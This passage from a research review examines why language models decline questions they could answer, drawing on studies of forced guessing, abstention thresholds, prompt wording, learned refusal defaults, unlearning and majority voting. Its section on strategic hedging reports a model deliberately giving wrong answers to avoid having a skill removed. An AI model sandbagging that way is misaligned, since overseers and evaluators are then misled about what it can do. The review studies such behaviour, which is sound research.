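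The effect nearly disappeared on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any set. A likelier explanation than difficulty or lettered answers is that "undetermined" is a normal verdict in formal logic, and both FLD and FOLIO contain other questions for which it is correct, while a medical exam question with four listed answers normally has a right one among them. Difficulty does not explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of the logical-reasoning set right yet chose "Unknown" for just 5.6% of it. Lettered answers do not explain it either, because relabelling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. If the formal-logic explanation is right, the 19.8-point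 drop is weak evidence of how often a model would decline to date a treaty it could date.

### Evidence from the reasoning and the layers

Ling and colleagues argue that the models reach the right answer internally before a late step replaces it with "Unknown". To test this, they had a small language model classify the reasoning before each answer as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The classifier did not find the correct verdict in 34.4% of the reasoning written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of the reasoning written with it. Adding the option therefore seems to have made the reasoning only slightly worse, while the accuracy of the final answers fell by 19.8 points.

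The declined questions provide much weaker support. On those, 40.6% of the reasoning pointed to the right verdict and 37.4% to the wrong one. When the reasoning took a side, it was right 52.0% of the time, which the researchers acknowledge is indistinguishable from chance. Their procedure also made the reader more likely to find a side. It split long passages into overlapping pieces and kept the piece with the strongest evidence in either direction, so an argument that the model tried and abandoned could determine the result.

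They also examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens converts the state of each layer into token probabilities as if it were the last. Offering "Unknown" raised the log-odds of that answer mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. By the final layer, the increase was 11.7 in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, 5.4 in the original version, and 0.6 in a version that had received reinforcement learning, or training by reward, without that fine-tuning. Some increase would be expected because only one of the two prompts listed "Unknown" as an answer, but the difference between versions suggests that fine-tuning on instructions strengthened the response to the option. The researchers did not check whether the earlier layers favored "true" or "false", so they did not show that the later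 layers overrode a correct answer.

The effect may be weaker in more capable models. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the untuned versions at the two smallest sizes, but the difference mostly disappeared at the two largest. The exact figures for the commercial models are also somewhat uncertain, because Ling and colleagues used copies hosted for a partner company, which they say performed very differently from the public versions.

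### A model trained to decline

Forced accuracy was much lower in a system that had learned when to decline. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a language model in two roles, searching Wikipedia and answering a question from the passages it found. In the answering role, the model earned a reward for a correct answer if the passages were sufficient, and for replying "unknown" if they were not. To keep it from declining too often, the researchers also trained it on sufficient passages mixed with irrelevant ones.

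They then repeated the questions a model had declined, leaving out the sentence that allowed "unknown", to force an answer. Averaged over seven question sets, Qwen3-8B got 10.94% of these right, compared with 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 12.89% and 47.72%. Qwen3-8B's forced accuracy was lowest, at 4.51%, on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Answers counted as right only if they exactly matched a reference answer, so these scores somewhat understate accuracy for both forced and voluntary answers.

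In this system, "unknown" meant that the passages did not contain the answer, so a model could correctly reply "unknown" and still remember the answer from earlier training. Before it was trained in this system, Qwen3-8B answered 18.8% of the questions correctly without seeing any passages. Memory may therefore account for some of its correct forced guesses. Such guesses would not make the original "unknown" misleading, because the instructions had asked about the passages.

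### When another model solves the problem

Another way to test whether a model declined too readily is to give the problem to a less cautious one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation to produce models with different levels of caution. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

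$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 91%, so a model that followed this rule perfectly would decline a problem it had a 90% chance of solving. Its "I don't know" would mean only that it was less than about 91% sure. Even if its forced guesses were right very often, that would not show it had broken the rule.

The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. On problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard test set, the most cautious version answered 62.9% correctly, got 2.8% wrong and declined 34.4%. The version trained without a penalty almost never declined and got 88.5% right. The researchers then passed each declined problem to the next less cautious version until one of them answered. Together, the other four versions solved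 about 79% of the problems the most cautious one had declined. The four versions trained with a penalty all declined the same 4.6% of problems, and the version trained without one solved just under a third of those.

Forcing a model to guess gives better evidence of whether it could solve a problem than seeing another model solve it. The five versions began from the same checkpoint and differed only in the penalty, so they are more alike than two unrelated models. But training changed each one separately. The version without a penalty lost nothing by attempting every problem, and may have learned methods that the cautious versions rarely practised. Mohamadi and colleagues say that the versions learned different ways of answering, not just different thresholds for declining. So one version could solve a problem that another cannot.

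The researchers also tested the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which of five to seven people always tell the truth and which always lie. They used a version trained with a penalty of 1 and repeated each puzzle it declined until it gave an answer, up to 64 attempts in all. The share of puzzles it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It was therefore right on about 79% of the declined puzzles that it eventually answered. Luck can explain little of this, because even a five-person puzzle has 32 possible solutions. This method resamples the model without forcing it to answer, since it could decline on every attempt.

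One puzzle closely resembles the treaty case. The version trained with a penalty of 10 declined it in 71.9% of attempts and solved it in the other 28.1%, so all its volunteered answers agreed. But like the eight volunteered years, these answers come only from attempts in which the model chose to answer. In a sample attempt that ended in "I don't know", it made useful progress and then stopped, citing the time spent and the puzzle's complexity. If the researchers had forced it to answer at that point, it might have given a different answer.

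### Allowing for chance and the choice of questions

A forced accuracy of 66% seems to show far more hidden knowledge than one of 11%, but the two studies had very different rates of lucky guesses. Let $P$ be the forced accuracy and $g$ the probability that a model without the answer guesses it. If a model that knows the answer always gives it, the share of answers it knows is

$$K = \frac{P-g}{1-g}$$

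For a true-or-false question, $g$ is one half, which gives the earlier formula, $2P - 1$. For most open questions, $g$ is close to zero, so $K$ is close to $P$.

| Study | Right when the model chose to answer | Right when forced | Chance | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, three models | about 91% | 66% | 50% | 32% |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54% | 11% | near 0 | about 11% |
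| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 13% | near 0 | about 13% |

The 91% in the first row is calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates that Ling and colleagues report, so their models, too, were much less accurate on the questions they declined. Correcting for chance reduces the difference between the studies from 55 points to about 21. If we use the rough figure of 57% for questions asked without the forcing message, the estimated share known would be 15%, close to the results for the retrieval system.

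The correction is only as accurate as the value of $g$. Half of the statements in FLD and FOLIO were true and half were false, but the ones the model declined to judge may not have been evenly divided. In one example, GPT-5.4-nano had to judge whether a set of facts made Jack "a thing and an iPhone". It chose "Uncertain" because the facts did not establish this. When it had to decide, it answered False, which was correct because the facts make Jack a human and not a phone. Failing to prove a statement is enough reason to prefer False in a forced choice, even if the model has not found a disproof. If two-thirds of the declined statements were false, a model that always answered False would get about 66% right without knowing any of the answers.

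The chance of guessing a treaty's year correctly depends on what else the model knows. If it could place the treaty in the 1980s but knew nothing more, it would guess the year correctly about one time in ten. A forced accuracy of 11% on such questions would then be almost no evidence that it knew the dates.

The choice of questions can matter even more. Ling and colleagues forced guesses only on questions that had a true-or-false answer, so every "Unknown" was a mistake. On a separate set of questions for which "Unknown" was correct, the models chose it 85.1% of the time. If the two kinds were mixed equally, only about 29% of the "Unknown" replies would be to questions with a true-or-false answer. Forcing a guess after every "Unknown" would then give a correct answer about 19% of the time, even though the models would be behaving exactly as they did in the study.

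How readily a model declines also determines which questions it is later forced to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), OLMo 3 7B got 32% of its forced answers right, but it had declined 483 of the 500 questions, so the forced questions included nearly all the easy ones. A model that declined only its hardest questions would have a lower forced accuracy even if it knew just as much.

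### One guess per question

None of these percentages measures how consistently a model guesses on any one question. Suppose a model declines 100 true-or-false questions and gets 66 right when forced to answer. It might give the same answer to each question every time, right on 66 and wrong on 34. Or it might answer each question correctly in 66% of conversations. Its expected accuracy is the same either way, but the average majority share is 100% in the first case and 66% in the second.

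Accuracy sets a lower limit on concentration. The most common answer to a question is at least as common as the right one, so the average majority share cannot be lower than the expected accuracy. For the logic questions this limit is 66%, not far above the 50% guaranteed by any two-way choice. For Qwen3-8B's forced answers it is only 11%, so the model could be giving a different answer almost every time or, for most questions, repeating the same wrong answer to each.

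Few studies appear to both force a guess and resample it. Ling and colleagues asked each declined question three more times with "Unknown" still available, and the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of them, which happens to match the forced accuracy. The abstentions were therefore fairly stable, but the researchers did not repeat the forced guesses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) may come closest. It asked the same 1,000 questions with and without an option to abstain and ran GPT-4o 20 times, but used the repeated runs only to score each question's difficulty.

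*Second Guess* (2026) compares a model's reply when it chooses from four answers with its reply when "I don't know" is added to the list. If the replies differ in any way, the method records an abstention. Two replies are too few to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. The treaty model gave 1987 in 85% of its twenty forced guesses, but two of those guesses chosen at random would differ 28% of the time, so comparing just two could easily classify the model as undecided.

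## Why would a model hedge on a question it answers consistently?

The treaty model may decline the plain question even if it nearly always guesses 1987 when forced to, because its preference for that year is not the only influence on whether it answers. Researchers have found that whether a model answers also depends on how sure it has to be, how the user words the prompt, and what training taught it to do with unfamiliar questions. Any of these could produce a hedge without any intent to mislead, but a hedge that served some purpose of the model's own would look the same to the user.

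### A high bar for answering

Training a model with a heavy penalty for errors, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, gives it an incentive to decline even when it is fairly confident. Ordinary models may also decline whenever their confidence is below some threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, tests this idea in the most detail.

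Researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and ran the experiment in four phases. In the first, the models had to pick one of the four options. In the second, they could abstain by picking a fifth. In the third, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the fourth, they told the models how confident to be before answering.

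Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that a model gave to the answer tokens in the first phase, rather than by resampling. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too high, so they recomputed them at a temperature of 4.1, which made its confidence roughly match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. This calibrated confidence predicted abstention in the second phase far better than question difficulty or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. They estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. However, the coefficients they publish for a simpler version, with confidence as the only predictor, give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%.

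Either bar is compatible with very consistent answers, because calibration made the probabilities more even across the options. A calibrated confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability above 99%. At a temperature of 1, and with the options in the same order, GPT-4o would choose the same option in at least 99 of 100 forced guesses on average, yet decline about half the time when allowed to. For a bar of 56%, the raw probability would be between about 73% and 99%, depending on how the model divided the rest among the other options. When a model's guesses are much more consistent than accurate, a hedge that matches its accuracy will seem to understate its belief.

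GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. If its answers to the questions it still answered did not change, the other 33.7 points of correct answers came from the questions it declined, so it would have been right on 33.7/56.6, or about 60%, of those. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, so the ones it declined would have been only somewhat harder for it.

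However, some of GPT-4o's answers did change. Its first choice was still the highest-ranked of the four options in only 82.0% of the second-phase trials. Without the assumption that its answers stayed the same, its original accuracy on the declined questions could have been as low as 36%. Even if it had originally been right on every question it later answered, those questions would account for only 43.4 percentage points of its 63.7% original accuracy, and the other 20.3 would have to come from the questions it declined.

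Luck also explains part of the 60%. Random choice among four options would be right 25% of the time, but some of the wrong options were easy to reject. For example, one question asked who received an engineering award in 2010, and one option was "Golden Gate". If GPT-4o guessed among all four options whenever it did not know, the earlier correction for chance implies that it knew roughly 46% of the answers it declined to give. If it could always rule out two wrong options and guessed between the other two, the estimate falls to 19%.

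The second-phase prompt also encouraged abstention. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option, but an abstention could reflect doubt that any option was correct rather than uncertainty about which was best.

In the same study, models tended to decline questions on which their preferences were less stable, as we would expect if they answered only when their confidence was high enough. DeepSeek's first choice remained its highest-ranked option 91.7% of the time on questions it answered in the second phase, compared with 67.4% on questions it declined. The figures were 90.4% and 76.7% for Qwen, and 77.5% and 66.9% for Gemma. The preferred option therefore stayed the same even on most of the declined questions.

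For the third phase, the researchers used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Their pattern was the difference between Gemma's average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and its average on 25 where it was not. They added or subtracted this pattern on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% without steering.

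Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered the fewest questions and 53.7% when it answered the most. If its answers to the questions it answered both times stayed the same, it was right on about 51% of the additional questions, twice the rate of random choice. Steering therefore turned many hedges into correct answers without adding any facts to the prompt.

It is less clear that steering worked by changing confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by ranking questions on the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and in the abstention option, so the resulting pattern may partly represent an inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. But a lower probability of choosing the abstention option is nearly the same as abstaining less, so this analysis does little to identify the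 cause.

Another result suggests how a model could strongly favour an answer and still decline to give it. In a separate pass, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only loosely with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. A model might therefore give 1987 a high probability, rate it poorly, and decline to answer.

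In the fourth phase, the models abstained more as the researchers raised the threshold for answering, but they didn't follow it exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. A user who asked it to answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong would still have received many refusals on questions that met that condition.

If the model hedges on the treaty question because it requires high confidence before answering, it should decline less often when mistakes matter less, and it should mostly say 1987 when it chooses to answer. It should also decline more often on questions where its guesses are less consistent when it is forced to answer. These patterns would be compatible with a sincere hedge if "I don't know" means "I am not sure enough to answer".

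### The wording of the prompt

A model's confidence can influence which questions it declines, while the wording of the prompt determines how many it declines. Moon tested this with 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts stated a scoring rule with a threshold $t$. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeded $t$. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

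The average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions were as follows.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

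When models already decline 93% of questions, a higher threshold can add at most 7 points. Moon therefore looked at four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points for these models, so the limit explains little of the result.

The line also both named a way to abstain and told the models to reply with nothing else. Asking only for short replies reduced abstention to 9%, while permitting the models to abstain, with no threshold or limit on format, raised it to 55%. Permission to abstain therefore seems to matter more than the limit on length. Two paraphrases of the scoring rule also gave abstention rates as far apart as 10% and 35%.

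The models often abstained when their answers were more likely right than wrong. Moon had them judge whether their own forced answers were true, and converted these judgments into probabilities using questions with known answers. Accepting every answer with a probability above 0.5 would have covered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. With the line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% at the same threshold. Their hedges were therefore a poor guide to whether they had a usable answer, though the study did not resample the answers to check their consistency.

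Moon also removed the need for the models to estimate their own accuracy. The prompt showed each model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Some models relied partly on their own view of the answer, which weakens the test for those models. But poor self-assessment alone is unlikely to explain why the threshold made so little difference.

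The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested responded to thresholds, so this insensitivity may be a weakness of small models. But the wording of the prompt still mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o made Gemma abstain on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds under 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The logic-puzzle study by Ling and colleagues also found that adding an "Unknown" option could produce many abstentions.

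Even after a model was trained to abstain, how often it answered still depended on the prompt's wording. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered 93% to 94%, although neither its knowledge nor the threshold had changed.

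Companies often place their own instructions before a chatbot conversation, and the user may not see them. If those instructions include a line inviting the treaty model to say when it is unsure, that line may cause most of its hedges. Rewording or removing the line should then affect how often the model declines much more than which year it favours.

### A reply learned for unfamiliar questions

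A model may also have learned to decline a certain kind of question, whatever answer it would otherwise give. An early account comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, who worked with Llama 2 7B. They began with fine-tuning examples that ask about things the model did not learn in its original training. The model has little basis for producing the right answer to each of these questions. It can still reduce its average error by learning one distribution of replies that suits the whole group:

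$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target reply or reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the training loss. Kang and colleagues call $P_{\text{unf}}$ an intelligent "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question. They propose that models default to it on new unfamiliar questions.

Researchers trained models on the same questions with different targets. When the target for every unfamiliar trivia question was "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to random questions, how often the model declined no longer depended on familiarity. In a multiple-choice version, half the unfamiliar examples had B as their target and half had C, and the model's predictions for unfamiliar new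 questions moved towards an even split between the two. A model can therefore learn "I don't know" as a default reply in the same way that it learns a default letter.

The way Kang and colleagues chose unfamiliar trivia questions could also lead a model to hedge on questions it answers consistently. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and counted how many were wrong. A question with 12 different wrong answers would get the same score as one with the same wrong answer 12 times. Training on "I don't know" for both would teach the model to decline even when it consistently preferred one wrong answer. If that preference survived the training, the model would still give the same answer when forced to guess. The hedge would then be good advice to the user, even though it didn't reflect how consistent the guesses were.

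Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined to answer when abstaining carried no penalty. With no penalty for abstaining, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%, so training could teach a model to decline by default and to answer only when it is fairly confident.

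In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later looked for such a default inside a deployed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable approximation of the network, in which many units, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features led to a reply, then checked their conclusions by changing the activity of the original model.

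When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default in any conversation with a user. For a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Batkin's name did not activate those features strongly enough, so the "can't answer" features stayed active.

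When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. It did not seem to have a strongly favoured answer when it refused. The researchers do not report how often the model chose each sport, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it shows that removing a default refusal can produce a guess even when the model has no stored fact to report.

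The default appears to depend on whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Features for known people and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The opposite could happen in the treaty case. The model might not recognise the treaty's name, which would leave the default in place, but still favour 1987 because of other information about the two countries. The researchers did not report an example of this.

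Their account is also incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan. Many of the experiments needed changes much larger than the model's natural activity. The researchers say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Other experiments have steered models towards or away from abstention. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports a test on 400 questions about songs, films and other things that a model did not know. Adding a pattern associated with unknown entities raised abstentions from 132 to 316. A scoring rule that looked for particular strings would have counted 369 abstentions among the steered replies, so the size of the effect depended partly on what the researchers counted as abstention. Successful steering also does not prove that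 the model relies on the same pattern when it declines unprompted, because adding enough of a pattern can change a reply even if the pattern normally plays little part in it.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the three reasons for abstaining that Wen and colleagues distinguished: an unclear question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in only one respect, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. For each reason, they averaged Qwen3-4B's internal activity on each side of 64 pairs and took the difference. The model declined more often when they added this difference to the activity in its middle layers, and less often when they subtracted it. Random patterns had no such effect.

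The patterns for the three reasons shared a component, and steering with one affected abstention for the others. A model may therefore say "I don't know" partly because a question is ambiguous or its subject is sensitive. This could be true even if the model gives the same guess each time it is forced to answer.

If hedging is a learned default, a model should hedge more on certain kinds of question, such as those with rare names, even when its forced guesses are as consistent as on other questions. For example, it should hedge less on treaties with familiar names than on obscure ones with the same majority share. Yona and colleagues warned about this sort of shallow habit.

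### Answers that training suppressed

Developers sometimes try to remove particular information from a finished model, such as private details or dangerous instructions, which is called unlearning. If the training teaches the model to say "I don't know" without removing the information, the model could still favour the original answer when forced to guess. The hedge would then have replaced a specific answer the model once gave, unlike a hedge that comes from a general default.

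However, most unlearning methods do not produce that reply. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods in *Unlearners Can Lie*, using questions about hazardous biology. The original model declined or expressed uncertainty on 1.85% of the open questions. After unlearning with three methods that disrupt the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, the rates were 1.36%, 3.58% and 8.76%. These models more often invented an answer. Methods that instead train a model away from the original text tended to produce repeated symbols or other abnormal output.

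One method, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" about the chosen subject, came much closer to this pattern. The model often declined open questions but still scored well when the researchers tested the same knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. It is good evidence that a model can hedge about information it still retains. But the researchers did not make the model guess repeatedly on the open questions, and a model can recognise the right option in a list without favouring it in an open reply.

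They also applied this fine-tuning to a model that had already undergone another form of unlearning. The model declined 63.4% of the questions when first asked, but only 26.2% when asked again in the same conversation. The researchers believed that the earlier unlearning had removed the knowledge, so a user who got an answer after a refusal could wrongly infer that the model still had it. An unstable refusal does not by itself show that a model kept the information, because the second reply might be invented.

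Multiple-choice tests can also make a model seem to hedge when it isn't hedging. Several models that had undergone unlearning often chose "I don't know" when it was the last of five options, mostly because they favored the last position. They chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when researchers put it there instead. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose each sentence about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

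Information that a model seems to have unlearned can reappear when the model is sampled repeatedly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the chance that at least one of several replies contains the answer that unlearning was meant to remove. For one common method, tested on facts about invented authors, that chance rose from 0.206 with one reply to 0.745 with 128. Testing with a single reply, or always taking the most likely token, can therefore make unlearning look more complete than it is.

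But the same measure also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622, for a model that the researchers had retrained without the facts in question. Evidently some answers could be guessed, and 128 attempts allow many guesses. The measure is also a poor guide to how strongly a model favours an answer. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each reply will appear at least once in 128 replies about 72% of the time. To show that unlearning left a preference behind, researchers would need to compare how often each model gives the answer, not just whether it ever does.

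In the published examples, unlearned models gave other names when asked for the name of an invented author. When asked about a news story, one produced a notice about external websites and another began a prayer. Whether the answer was hidden or lost, none of these replies expressed doubt, so they are not examples of a model hedging and then giving a consistent guess.

Some training methods teach models to hedge explicitly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes training with a pool of 100 ways to decline, so that the model doesn't rely on one stock phrase. After this training, the model gave variations of these phrases where it had previously supplied details about invented people. A hedge from such a model would be a trained response to a subject. The training could leave the model with a strong preference for its old answer, but this would have to be checked for each model.

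If suppression explains the model's hedging about the treaty, the model should once have answered the question readily, and it should now hedge mostly on the subject its developers targeted. An ordinary user usually can't check either prediction. Developers also have no obvious reason to suppress the date of a minor fishing treaty, so suppression is a more plausible explanation when the information is private or dangerous.

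### Hedging for a purpose

A model hedges strategically when it says "I don't know" because that reply serves some goal. Such hedging should depend on the consequences of answering. Suppose the treaty model declines to give the date when told that developers will retrain any model that knows it, but readily answers 1987 when told that they will not. If the two prompts were otherwise alike and the model's guesses were equally consistent when it was forced to answer, the difference would be some evidence that the hedging is strategic.

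In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer multiplication problems right after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. The model gave wrong answers rather than claiming not to know, so the result is evidence of deliberate underperformance in general. It suggests that a model could hedge strategically, but it does not show how often models do so, or whether they do it with ordinary factual questions.

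The abstention experiments described above gave models little reason to conceal what they knew, but one result from Kumaran and colleagues bears on concealment. If Gemma had often declined to give answers it had internally identified as correct, its activity just before answering should have contained information about correctness that helped to predict abstention. After accounting for the two measures of confidence, the researchers found almost no such information (AUROC 0.51). Gemma's abstentions in that experiment therefore appear to have followed its confidence, with no sign that it was withholding answers it recognised as right. The result might have been different if the prompt had given Gemma a reason to conceal them.

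Rewards during training make it harder to tell whether a hedge has a purpose. The model that Kang and colleagues trained declined unfamiliar questions because declining had earned a higher reward than guessing. Moon cites work in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain led a model to abstain every time. Hedging was useful during training in both cases, but that does not mean the model was pursuing a reward when it later replied to a user. Training may just have made the hedge more likely. Calling a hedge strategic would require evidence that its expected effects influenced the reply.

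The treaty case does not supply that evidence. Counting the hedges and guesses measures the gap between them, but every one of these explanations allows a model to decline often and still favour 1987 when it has to guess. A model could withhold an answer that it gives in 85% of its guesses because its bar for answering is high, because it was invited to abstain, because it declines by default on obscure subjects, or because its training targeted the topic.

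An experiment on strategic hedging needs control prompts with similar wording and different consequences, because changing the stakes in a prompt also changes its wording. A warning that a correct answer will lead to retraining may make the question seem like a trick. It may also suggest caution, which could make the model require more confidence before it answers or trigger a learned refusal. Such effects can be large, as in Moon's results, where a single line with no mention of consequences raised abstention by 71 points.

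## How well does agreement predict a correct answer?

There is no fixed way to convert agreement into a probability of being right. Suppose a model, when forced to guess, names 1987 in 17 of 20 conversations. In one test, a model's most common answers were right about as often as the model gave them, which would make 1987 roughly 85% likely. In another, when at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, the model was right only 52% of the time. Much depends on whether a model's wrong answers vary or repeat the same mistake.

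### The case for majority voting

The idea that agreement indicates accuracy owes much to a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, whereas faulty solutions are less likely to agree on an answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM scored 56.5% with a single solution built from the most likely tokens and 74.4% with this method. The most common answer was also right more often when more of the solutions agreed with it, and the researchers suggested that low agreement could warn users that a model does not know.

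Voting finds the right answer only if that answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If it divides the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though the winning answer has a larger share of the samples (about 60% instead of 40%).

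In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. A question that a model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 45% of the time can gain up to 55 if no wrong answer is more common.

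The model's confidence in each sample did not help identify the right one. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically still assigned its chosen letter at least 780 million times the probability of the next one. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried weighting votes by various confidence signals, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably beat a plain vote.

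Voting also adds little on tests where models already get almost every question right. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models a law school admission test and found that sampling several responses made no meaningful difference. GPT-5 was already right about 99% of the time.

### Asking the same question 100 times

The test most like the treaty case comes from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one undisputed answer. About a third of the answers are dates. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, prompting the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. They then compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right.

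Every model tested was more likely to be correct when it gave the same answer more often. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer it gave 85% of the time had about an 85% chance of being right. Frequency matched accuracy less closely for the other models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was consistently too high.

The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. This probably lowered accuracy at any given level of agreement, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. But the researchers grouped answers by comparing strings, which can treat "1998" and "October 1998" as different answers. That lowers an answer's measured frequency without making it less accurate, so models look less overconfident than they are.

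Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested newer models from five companies and grouped answers by meaning. In most combinations of model and question set, an answer's frequency was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Choosing the most common answer and measuring its share in the same samples introduces bias, so they chose the answer from one batch and measured its share in another. The treaty user could choose 1987 from the first ten guesses and count it in the next ten. This tends to underestimate the top answer's share slightly, because the most common answer in the first batch is sometimes not the model's most common answer overall, but the error shrinks as the batches grow.

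### What high agreement was worth

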